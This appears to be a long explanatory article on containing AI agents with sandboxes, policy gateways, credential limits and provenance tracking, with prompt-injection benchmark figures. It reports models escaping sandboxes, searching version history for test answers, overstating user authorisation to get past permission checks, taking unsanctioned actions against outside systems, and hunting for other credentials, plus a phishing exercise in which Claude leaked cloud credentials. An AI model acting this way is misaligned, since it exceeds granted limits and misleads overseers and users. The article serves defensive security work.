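# Containing Generative AI Models with Sandboxes, Operational Limits and Provenance Tracking

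## What does it mean to contain a generative model at the level of the workflow?

A generative AI model, such as the large language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. Developers make this possible by connecting the model to software that carries out the actions it proposes. The model and the software together make up an agent. Containing an agent means building limits into the software so that certain things cannot happen, whatever text the model produces.

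Containing a model at the level of the workflow means limiting what the software around the model does in response to its output. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a report in a shared folder and email a summary to a colleague, Maria. The workflow first assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and a description of the available tools, here one for reading files and one for sending email. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the names of the file-reading tool and the report. The tool call is only a request, and the workflow fulfills it by opening the file and adding its contents to the model's input. The model then produces a second tool call with Maria's address and the summary, and the workflow sends the email from the user's account. Ordinary software carried out every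 step that touched a disk or a network, and it could have refused any of them.

Now suppose the report contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole folder to an outside address. If the model follows it, that is a prompt injection, in which text the model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives a similar example in the system card (the safety document for a model) for its model Claude Opus 5, and adds that such attacks scale well. An attacker who plants the text on one public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, without knowing who runs them.

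### The parts of a contained workflow

The vocabulary for dealing with this comes from operating systems and is mostly decades old. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and security firms, applies it to agents.

Its central component is the reference monitor, which checks each requested action against a policy before the action happens. In the email task the policy might be "read only from this folder, send only to Maria". If the model falls for the trick and requests a call that would forward the folder to a stranger, the call fails the check and the workflow never runs it. The position paper does not count a prohibited action blocked in this way as a security violation.

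That only works if no request can get around the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation. If the agent can also run code, for example, checking the email tool is not enough, because a program can open its own network connection. The monitor must check that route too, which is difficult because of what the paper describes as a semantic gap between the policies people write, which concern things like "confidential reports" and "outsiders", and the files, bytes and network addresses that an operating system handles.

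The operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the reference monitor form the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system's security to hold. Engineers try to keep it small because a bug in any part of it can defeat the other protections. The model is outside the trusted computing base, and the tools and the text they return generally are too. The position paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, so any interface the model can reach must safely handle hostile input, much as an operating system must handle whatever a malicious program sends it.

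The policy should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its task needs. This reduces the blast radius, the most damage the component could do if it failed or if someone took it over. An agent with all of the user's file and email permissions could leak every document the user can open, whereas one that can read a single folder and email only Maria could leak only that folder, and only to her. The hidden text could still cause this restricted agent to send Maria a false summary, and no reference monitor would block the email, because the policy allows it.

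### Changing what a model tends to do

The other approach is to work on the model so that it ignores the hidden line. Developers train models to resist injected instructions, write system prompts that warn against them, and add classifiers, which are smaller models that scan incoming text or outgoing actions for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, distinguishes these model-level measures, which shape what an agent tends to do, from workflow-level measures such as sandboxes and network restrictions, which set what it is able to do.

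Classifiers run in the workflow and can block actions, as reference monitors do, but their judgements are learned and therefore probabilistic. Anthropic found that the classifier in Claude Code, its programming agent, misses about 17% of the overeager actions it is meant to catch. In terms of what they guarantee, classifiers belong with the model-level defences.

These defences have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. By May 2026, Anthropic reported success rates on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts (the attacker adjusts each try based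 on the last). Anthropic then retired that benchmark because its models scored so well that the results no longer distinguished one release from the next.

The replacement is harder. It builds on a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people hunted for attacks on leading models. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers picked because they worked across several models. Anthropic reports that 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

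If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 3.1% and *k* at 15, that is about 38%, nearly double the rate observed for Sol. Successes seem to cluster in some scenarios, while others hold up against repeated attempts. So one cannot simply extrapolate from the single-attempt rate, though repeated attempts clearly raise the chance of at least one success.

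The rates also depend heavily on who built the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, attacks hidden in content that agents process had success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against its sibling Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order reverses on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Sol is the most robust of the three and Luna the least, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. A success rate applies to a model under a particular set of attacks, so it doesn't give the odds that a real deployment faces.

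Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in three kinds of work against attackers who refine their methods. All the figures below are for models using extended thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
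| Operating a desktop | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The choice of measure matters greatly in the coding row, where only about one attempt in 200 worked against the unprotected Opus 5, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The tests favour the attacker by letting it practise against the target system, which real attackers can rarely do. This advantage is smaller in coding, because the attacker trained on earlier models and then used the same methods on Opus 5. In the browsing row, no attempt succeeded, which is impressive given ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

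Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model had become easier to fool with text that users paste in themselves.

The same weakness appeared in February 2026, in a controlled exercise that Anthropic describes. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that read like routine work instructions, but one of the steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The 0.1% that Anthropic reported three months later came from injection tests, which put the attacker's text in a document or a tool's output, where an instruction is out of place. In the exercise, the text came from the user, whose instructions the model is meant to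 follow. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing connection and using a file boundary to keep the credentials out of reach.

### Why the workflow treats the model as untrusted

More training may not bring these low rates to zero because of how language models process text. A database can keep a command separate from the data a customer types into a form, and programmers have used that separation for decades to stop attackers from smuggling in commands. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the report as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in its design marks one part as instructions to follow and another as material to work on. Training can teach the model to tell them apart most of the time.

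Whether training could ever do so reliably is unsettled. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but grants that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based separation of instructions and data, and it leaves open whether someone could build a model that provably keeps the two apart. A conjecture seems the right strength of claim, because the evidence is a long record of broken defences, going back to image classifiers, rather than a proof.

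A designer doesn't need to settle the question, though, and can treat the model as untrusted without predicting its behaviour. An operating system treats every program this way, including the harmless ones, so that its guarantees hold whichever program turns out to be faulty. If the reference monitor will not send email to strangers, that guarantee still holds when the model is replaced, when attackers find a new method, or when training has left a flaw that nobody has noticed.

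The position paper acknowledges that workflow-level controls take engineering effort, slow things down and sometimes block legitimate work. Someone also has to write the policy, which is easy when the rule is "Send only to Maria." But if a user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever the report names as project lead, the right recipient isn't known until the agent has read the document that might contain the attack. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. This is harder for an agent, whose task arrives in plain language and changes as the work goes on. Enforcement only helps if the policy is right, and the position paper lists turning such requests into enforceable rules as an open research problem.

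So developers use both kinds of defence. Model-level defences make failures rarer and handle cases that no rule covers. Workflow-level defences limit the damage a failure can do, which matters more as agents get more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

### Where the harm comes from

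Outside attackers are only one source of risk, although prompt injection gets most of the attention. Anthropic groups the risks by where they start.

User misuse means directing an agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. Examples include having an agent bypass a tedious check or running a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has watched Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two later models, describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A more capable model misreads fewer situations, but it also finds more routes around a restriction. Recent test results are encouraging.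 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. These lower tendencies do not guarantee that a model will stay within its limits.

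Outside attackers, finally, work through the material an agent reads, or attack the workflow's own software in the conventional way.

The categories sometimes overlap. In the phishing exercise, an outsider wrote the instructions, a well-meaning user submitted them and the model complied, so it is debatable whose failure it was. Unlike a classifier that looks for suspicious intent, a boundary on the environment does not depend on the answer, because nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them.

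### What each defence controls

A sandbox determines what an action can reach. In the email task, the agent's code might run in an environment whose only folder is the shared one. Operational boundaries determine what the agent may do with what it can reach: which tools it may call, with which recipients, for how long, and when a person has to approve. Provenance tracking records where each piece of data came from. If the workflow has recorded that an email address came from the report rather than the user, it can block that address as a recipient.

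Provenance tracking covers a gap left by sandboxes and operational limits. A sandbox controls whether an agent gets a report, but once the agent has it, the sandbox doesn't affect whether a sentence in the report determines who receives an email.

Developers also run models as agents during training and in tests of what the models can do, and those runs need boundaries of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sandboxing in training and evaluations separately from sandboxing in the company's internal deployments. Containment is especially important in tests of hacking ability, because testers commonly run the model without its usual safeguards to measure its full ability. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of such a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines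 a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and, in 9 of 43 runs, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

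## How does a sandbox limit what a model's actions can reach?

What an agent can reach depends on the setup of the machine that runs its code, regardless of the agent's instructions. A sandbox limits which of that machine's files, network connections and system functions the code can use.

### One command, from request to refusal

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests. The model produces a tool call containing a shell command, like one a programmer would type into a terminal. The workflow may first check the command's text against rules such as "ask before deleting anything". If it passes, the workflow starts a process (a running program) and restricts it before any of the project's code runs.

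The model does nothing more until the tests finish. The processor runs ordinary programs in a mode that gives them no direct access to the disk or the network. To open a file, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the restrictions on the process. If the file is in the project folder, the kernel opens it. If the file is the private key that the developer uses to log in to other machines, and the restrictions exclude it, the kernel returns an error. The workflow then passes the error message to the model as the result of its tool call.

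When tests run in a sandbox, any program they start inherits the same restrictions, which is the main advantage over checking the command's text. A command to run the tests executes whatever the test files contain, including anything an attacker has added. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a Linux sandbox they built for agents and note that blocking a program by name cannot stop hostile code, which can rename or reimplement the program. A restriction on system calls still applies, because the renamed program has to go through the kernel to open the same file.

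Some decisions depend on details that only exist once the program is running, such as the address it is about to connect to. Sandlock has the kernel enforce the rules that can be fixed in advance, such as which folders are writable, and sends the rest to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The kernel pauses the system call until the supervisor replies. The program might still change the address in memory after the supervisor has checked it and before the kernel uses it, which is an old problem in systems security. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The supervisor refuses any request it can't check safely.

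The checking code also has to be out of the agent's reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar systems. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text processing could interfere with the file checks. Operating systems avoid this by giving the kernel privileges that ordinary programs lack. Pirch and colleagues found that standard techniques of this sort would fix many of the weaknesses they saw.

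### What the sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox runs on a computer called its host. Forms of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host the confined code can interact with, which matters because a bug in any shared part might let the code out. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) sorts these forms by whether the boundary lies inside a language runtime, inside the host's kernel, or between two separate kernels.

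**Language runtimes.** A language runtime is software that executes programs written in a particular format and controls what they can do. The main example is WebAssembly, which began as a way to run fast code in web browsers. Each WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can interact with the host only through functions that the host provides. If the host provides no function for opening files, the program can't open any. This holds only if the runtime and the provided functions work correctly.

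Programs run moderately slower in WebAssembly. According to *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026), the faster runtimes execute a standard set of numerical programs within 20% of native time on x86-64 processors and within 35% on Arm ones. Calls to host functions add further delay. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) measured a 23.6% slowdown on similar programs with a different runtime. Compatibility is a bigger obstacle for agents, because WebAssembly runs only programs compiled for it, and coding agents mostly use tools built for ordinary operating systems. Only two of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists rely on a language runtime.

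A process sandbox runs an ordinary program on the host's own kernel but restricts what it can do. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework applies the restrictions. On Linux, developers combine several components. Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp filters the system calls it can make. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, which give a process its own view of resources such as the file system and the network.

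This option adds the least overhead. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock, which uses Landlock and seccomp, added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Redis, a database that makes many system calls, ran as fast inside it as outside, within measurement noise. When the supervisor has to check network traffic, the round trip for a small message rises from 20 to 55 microseconds, but a call to a language model takes thousands of times longer than that.

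The weakness of a process sandbox is that it relies on the whole host kernel being secure. Red Hat, which ships a process sandbox for agents called OpenShell, writes that a manipulated agent cannot bypass controls in the kernel. This holds against persuasion, because no wording changes what a system-call filter permits, but a kernel bug can still let an agent bypass those controls. According to the documentation for gVisor, a sandbox from Google, a program confined by a filter still calls the host's kernel, so a flaw in any system call the filter allows can expose the host. Developers can narrow the filter if they know which calls a program needs, but an agent might run almost anything, so its filter has to leave much of the kernel open. Wang and Zheng don't try to defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a virtual machine for hostile code from many customers on shared machines.

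**Containers.** A container packages a program with its own set of files and runs it on the host's kernel, using namespaces and limits on memory and processor time. Docker is the best-known container tool. The confined code sees the container's files instead of the host's, which makes the environment easy to reproduce and discard. Containers have the same trust problem as process sandboxes because they share the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is present in all of them.

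*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that containers can run computations at close to native speed because their processes use the host kernel directly. But containers take longer to start. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock, and Redis in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. When confined code requests its own process number, for example, gVisor intercepts the system call and looks the number up in its own table, without involving the host kernel. If a call does need the host, the Sentry makes a limited set of system calls under a strict filter, and a slightly more privileged helper process handles requests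 that the Sentry cannot serve. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, to get out.

The slowdown depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that gVisor does not slow raw computation, because the processor still runs the program's instructions directly. System calls are slower. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting one at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call, although the project has since changed its default interception method. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users were unlikely to notice the added delay.

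**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to isolate the virtual machine from the host. If the confined code takes over the guest kernel, it controls only the virtual machine and must still defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. This isolation depends on the hypervisor, its virtual devices and the hardware working correctly. Neither gVisor nor an ordinary virtual machine stops side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor.

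Companies that host agents for many customers mostly use microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. *Tide* (2026) describes them as the sandbox of choice on platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B, because customers there share physical machines and need stronger isolation than a shared kernel provides. A later section covers whether virtual machines will contain more capable models.

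Virtual machines use memory and take time to start, and published startup times vary widely. Wang and Zheng give rough figures for several systems, and *Nanvix* (2026) reports measurements of two of them on a server.

| Isolation | Startup in Wang and Zheng | Median first start in *Nanvix* |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (process sandbox) | about 6 ms | not measured |
| Bubblewrap (process sandbox) | about 30 ms | not measured |
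| Docker (container) | about 300 ms | not measured |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 161 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | about 100 ms | 1,055 ms |

The tenfold gap for Firecracker probably comes from ending the measurement at different points, since a virtual machine can boot well before the software inside it is ready for work. Medians also don't show how slow the slowest starts are, and one gVisor start in a hundred took more than 1,185 milliseconds.

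How a sandbox is prepared can affect its startup time as much as the form of isolation does. *Readie* (2026) reports that restoring a sandbox from a snapshot, a saved copy of its running state, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds and avoided loading software packages. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that startup times differed by more than a factor of 100 between environments, and that a hosted sandbox service started faster than even a single container. For the heaviest tasks, a cloud virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long overall as that service, because the work itself took longer. Startup time therefore seriously slows an agent that launches a new environment for each of dozens of short commands a minute, but has little effect on one that works in the same virtual machine for hours.

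A stronger design puts the policy checks in a separate virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and every file and network request from the agent has to go through the supervisor. The policy still holds if the agent takes over its own kernel, and even the host's operating system can't read or alter the traffic between the two machines. This protection relies on trusting the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine. On a development board, data throughput between the two machines was 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in the same machine. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks, which seldom move data that fast.

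### What goes into the sandbox

An operator has to decide what to put inside a sandbox, as well as how strong to make its boundary. Even in the best virtual machine available, an agent can still leak a password that is stored there.

**Files.** A sandbox can start with none of the user's files. The operator then mounts the folders that the task needs, making them visible inside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. A mounted folder can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, which may be outside the folder. Cowork therefore has to work out where a link leads before it checks whether the path is allowed.

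Some project files can also affect what happens outside the sandbox. Some editors and agents load settings from the project folder when they start, and those settings can name programs to run. An agent that could change these settings might get code to run later without restrictions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to such files even in folders that are otherwise writable.

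**Network access.** The safest starting point is to allow no network access. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. The command can reach the outside only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects to allowed destinations for it. Programs that don't use the proxy, including most database clients, can't connect even to allowed destinations.

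File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system to give itself network access.

**Credentials.** Passwords and access tokens are safest outside the sandbox, in a component that uses them on the agent's behalf. For example, when Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to upload and to which branch, then attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub. The agent can therefore publish its work without the real token entering the sandbox, where it could be stolen.

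**Disposal.** An operator can also delete the environment after each task, along with anything an attacker left in it. This deletes useful work too, unless someone saves it elsewhere. Sandlock offers a more limited version for individual commands, holding a command's file changes in a separate layer so the workflow can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. Neither method can take back data already sent over the network.

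### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products differently. Anthropic says the choice depends on where the code runs and how well the typical user can judge what the agent is doing.

The chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. These limits keep the potential damage small, but the agent can do less without a lasting workspace or the user's files. A failure would mainly threaten Anthropic's own systems and other customers, so Anthropic prepared for launch mostly with conventional server security.

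Claude Code needs access to a developer's files, so it runs on the developer's own machine. It originally asked for permission before each write, shell command or network connection, on the assumption that developers could read a command and judge it. Within weeks, users were approving requests less and less carefully. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, based on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside the sandbox run mostly without interruption, which cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

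The sandbox has sizeable gaps by default. Users have to turn it on, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting forbids that. It covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs that connect Claude to other services run with the user's full access. A command that fails in the sandbox may run again outside it, though the standard mode requires the user's approval first. Administrators can close several of these gaps. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises users who want Claude to work unattended to put all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the process sandbox.

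In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was small and recruited mostly through professional and university networks, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

Cowork's users may never have used a terminal, so Anthropic decided that it could not expect them to judge shell commands. It therefore gave Cowork a full virtual machine, using the virtualisation software built into macOS and Windows. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

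At first, Cowork's agent loop, which repeatedly sends input to the model and carries out its tool calls until the task is done, also ran inside the sandbox. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless click on an approval request can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork had no outside process with the authority to make such exceptions.

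It also made the whole product unusable if anything failed while the virtual machine was starting. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user fix it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs. The guarantee is somewhat narrower, though. An attacker who exploited a bug in the agent loop would once have still been inside the virtual machine, but would now be exploiting a program on the user's own computer. The hosted platforms that *Tide* describes keep the loop inside the microVM.

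Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers to the host. These programs give the agent extra abilities, such as querying a database on the same computer, and some of them could not work inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

### When the user supplies the harmful instruction

The February 2026 phishing exercise shows what these limits are for. An employee pasted an emailed prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same well-made prompt, so the rate doesn't measure how often phishing would work in general, but it does show that the success wasn't due to chance.

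A classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

The attack fails if either the credentials file or the outside server is out of reach. The three designs differ in how much of this protection they provide by default. In claude.ai, the code can't reach the user's files, and in Cowork, the credentials folder is outside the virtual machine unless the user mounts it.

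Claude Code's protection depends on its settings. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, except those that someone has listed as blocked. The network limit would then have to stop the command from sending the credentials out. In the standard interactive mode, Claude Code asks the user before a command connects to a new destination, and an employee who trusted the email might well approve. A stricter setting refuses unlisted destinations without asking. Blocking shell commands from reading a credential file doesn't block Claude's file-reading tool, which needs a separate rule.

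After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack so colleagues could discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Where isolation stops helping

A sandbox cannot distinguish harmful uses of a permission from harmless ones. If an agent has permission to write to a folder and delete its files, the sandbox will also let it fill the folder with wrong figures or delete a year's work. Abdollahi and colleagues state that this limit applies even to Airlock, which enforces its policy against an agent that has taken over its own kernel. Mounting a folder without permission to delete reduces the possible damage, but the agent can still overwrite a file with nonsense.

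A sandbox also does little to protect data that someone has deliberately put inside it. gVisor's *Performance Guide* gives the example of a trusted database, where an attacker who takes it over can reach users' records without breaking out of the sandbox. Similarly, if an agent is given a folder of confidential contracts, the sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the agent but leaves the contracts exposed to anything that goes wrong inside. Anthropic warns that any permitted network connection can leak data that the agent can read. The files that Claude reads also go to Anthropic or another provider for processing, with or without a sandbox.

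Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork found that this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing, because the virtual machine appears to the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic instead lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

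Logging at the boundary can provide some of the visibility, since every request has to pass through it. OpenShell produces a security record of each network connection and file access, in a format that common monitoring tools can read as events happen. Airlock's supervisor logs each file and network operation it handles, on a machine the agent cannot alter. These logs record what crossed the boundary, but not the computation inside the sandbox that led to it.

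## How are limits set on tools, networks, credentials and approvals?

An agent in a sandbox with an email program and a network connection can email anyone. Operational limits restrict what the agent can do, and software can enforce most of these limits by checking each tool call against a fixed rule. Approvals are the exception, because they rely on the judgement of a person or, increasingly, of a second model.

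### Checking a tool call against a written policy

Developers write the rules in a policy language, which a program can evaluate without having to interpret anyone's wishes. One such language is Cedar, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, created and released as open source. A Cedar rule for the email task might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when { context.input.recipient == "maria@example.com" };
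```

The principal is the user the agent is acting for, and `context.input` holds the arguments from the model's tool call. In AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, a gateway between the agent and its tools acts as the reference monitor. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the policy is kept outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

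When the model calls the email tool to write to Maria, the gateway holds the call and gives the policy engine the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. The rule above permits the call, so the gateway passes it to the tool. If the recipient is a stranger, the gateway refuses the call, because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. Cedar also has "forbid" rules, which override every "permit" rule regardless of the order in which the engine reads them.

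The check's reliability depends on where each fact it uses comes from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may offer bulk discounts only to Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, so a Gold customer who persuades the model that she is Platinum still gets no discount. But the quantity comes from the model's tool call. If the model enters 50 for a Platinum customer's order of ten, the call passes the check unless the ordering system catches the mistake.

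Cedar leaves out loops and other features of ordinary programming languages. This keeps checks fast and lets software analyse the rules mathematically before anyone uses them. The analysis can find a rule that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, or a "forbid" rule that cancels out a "permit" rule. It can also show what an edit changes. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator loosens a rule by adding a condition to its exception, although the edit looks like a tightening. The exception now covers fewer orders, so the agent can discount 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have excluded.

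Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. It therefore can't enforce a rule such as "spend no more than $500 in total", which depends on earlier purchases. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. AWS gives the example of a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved the sale within the past hour.

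Another common language is Rego, used by the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent. Microsoft (2026) has released a toolkit, still in public preview, that checks every agent action against rules in Rego, Cedar or a simpler configuration format. Microsoft reports that 99% of checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond. It says the toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, because the model reads those descriptions too.

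A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so the sandbox still has to block other routes to the same services.

### Tools and commands

Read-only access is the simplest limit on a tool. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can change live data. Read-only access protects the data from damage but not from disclosure, since an agent that can read a customer's record can also repeat it in an email.

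A tool that runs shell commands is harder to limit because it can perform thousands of different actions. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs its coding agent Codex internally, using rules that sort commands by their opening words. Codex can view proposed code changes or inspect a computing cluster without approval, while other rules block dangerous commands or send them for review.

A command's name doesn't show everything it can do. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe IBM's security tests of a commercial assistant that fixes reported bugs. The developers had based its list of permitted commands on those that agents often used in benchmarks. Some of these had little-known features that could start other programs, and the checker skipped its list of banned commands once it found a match on the permitted list. *Agent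 Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that Claude Code once ran a common network-diagnostic command without asking for approval, although the command could send data to an outside server. Command lists help reduce interruptions, but the sandbox still has to limit what each command can reach.

Another approach is to give the model a programming language in which forbidden actions can't be expressed. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short program for each action, and a compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs. The program can use only the functions and data the developer has made available at that point, so an agent without a network function can't write a valid program that opens a connection. The check also prevents half-finished actions. In one example, the model's program would deduct 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the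 surrounding code expects a number. The compiler rejects the program, so the balance stays at 100.

On a web-research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs the model wrote, and the model used the error messages to try again. The agent solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service and similar tasks, about as many as a conventional agent. So the restriction seems to reduce the agent's ability only slightly, at least with a capable model. The stricter permission checks are optional, and the guarantee depends on the compiler and on the developer's choice of functions.

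### Credentials

A credential carries its own limits, and the service that accepts it enforces them. If an agent's token for a document store allows only reading, the store will reject an edit even if the workflow's own checks fail to block it.

Agents don't always stick to the credentials they were given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. It was trying to finish the job, and nobody had attacked it. A token it found might have belonged to a different task and had much wider permissions.

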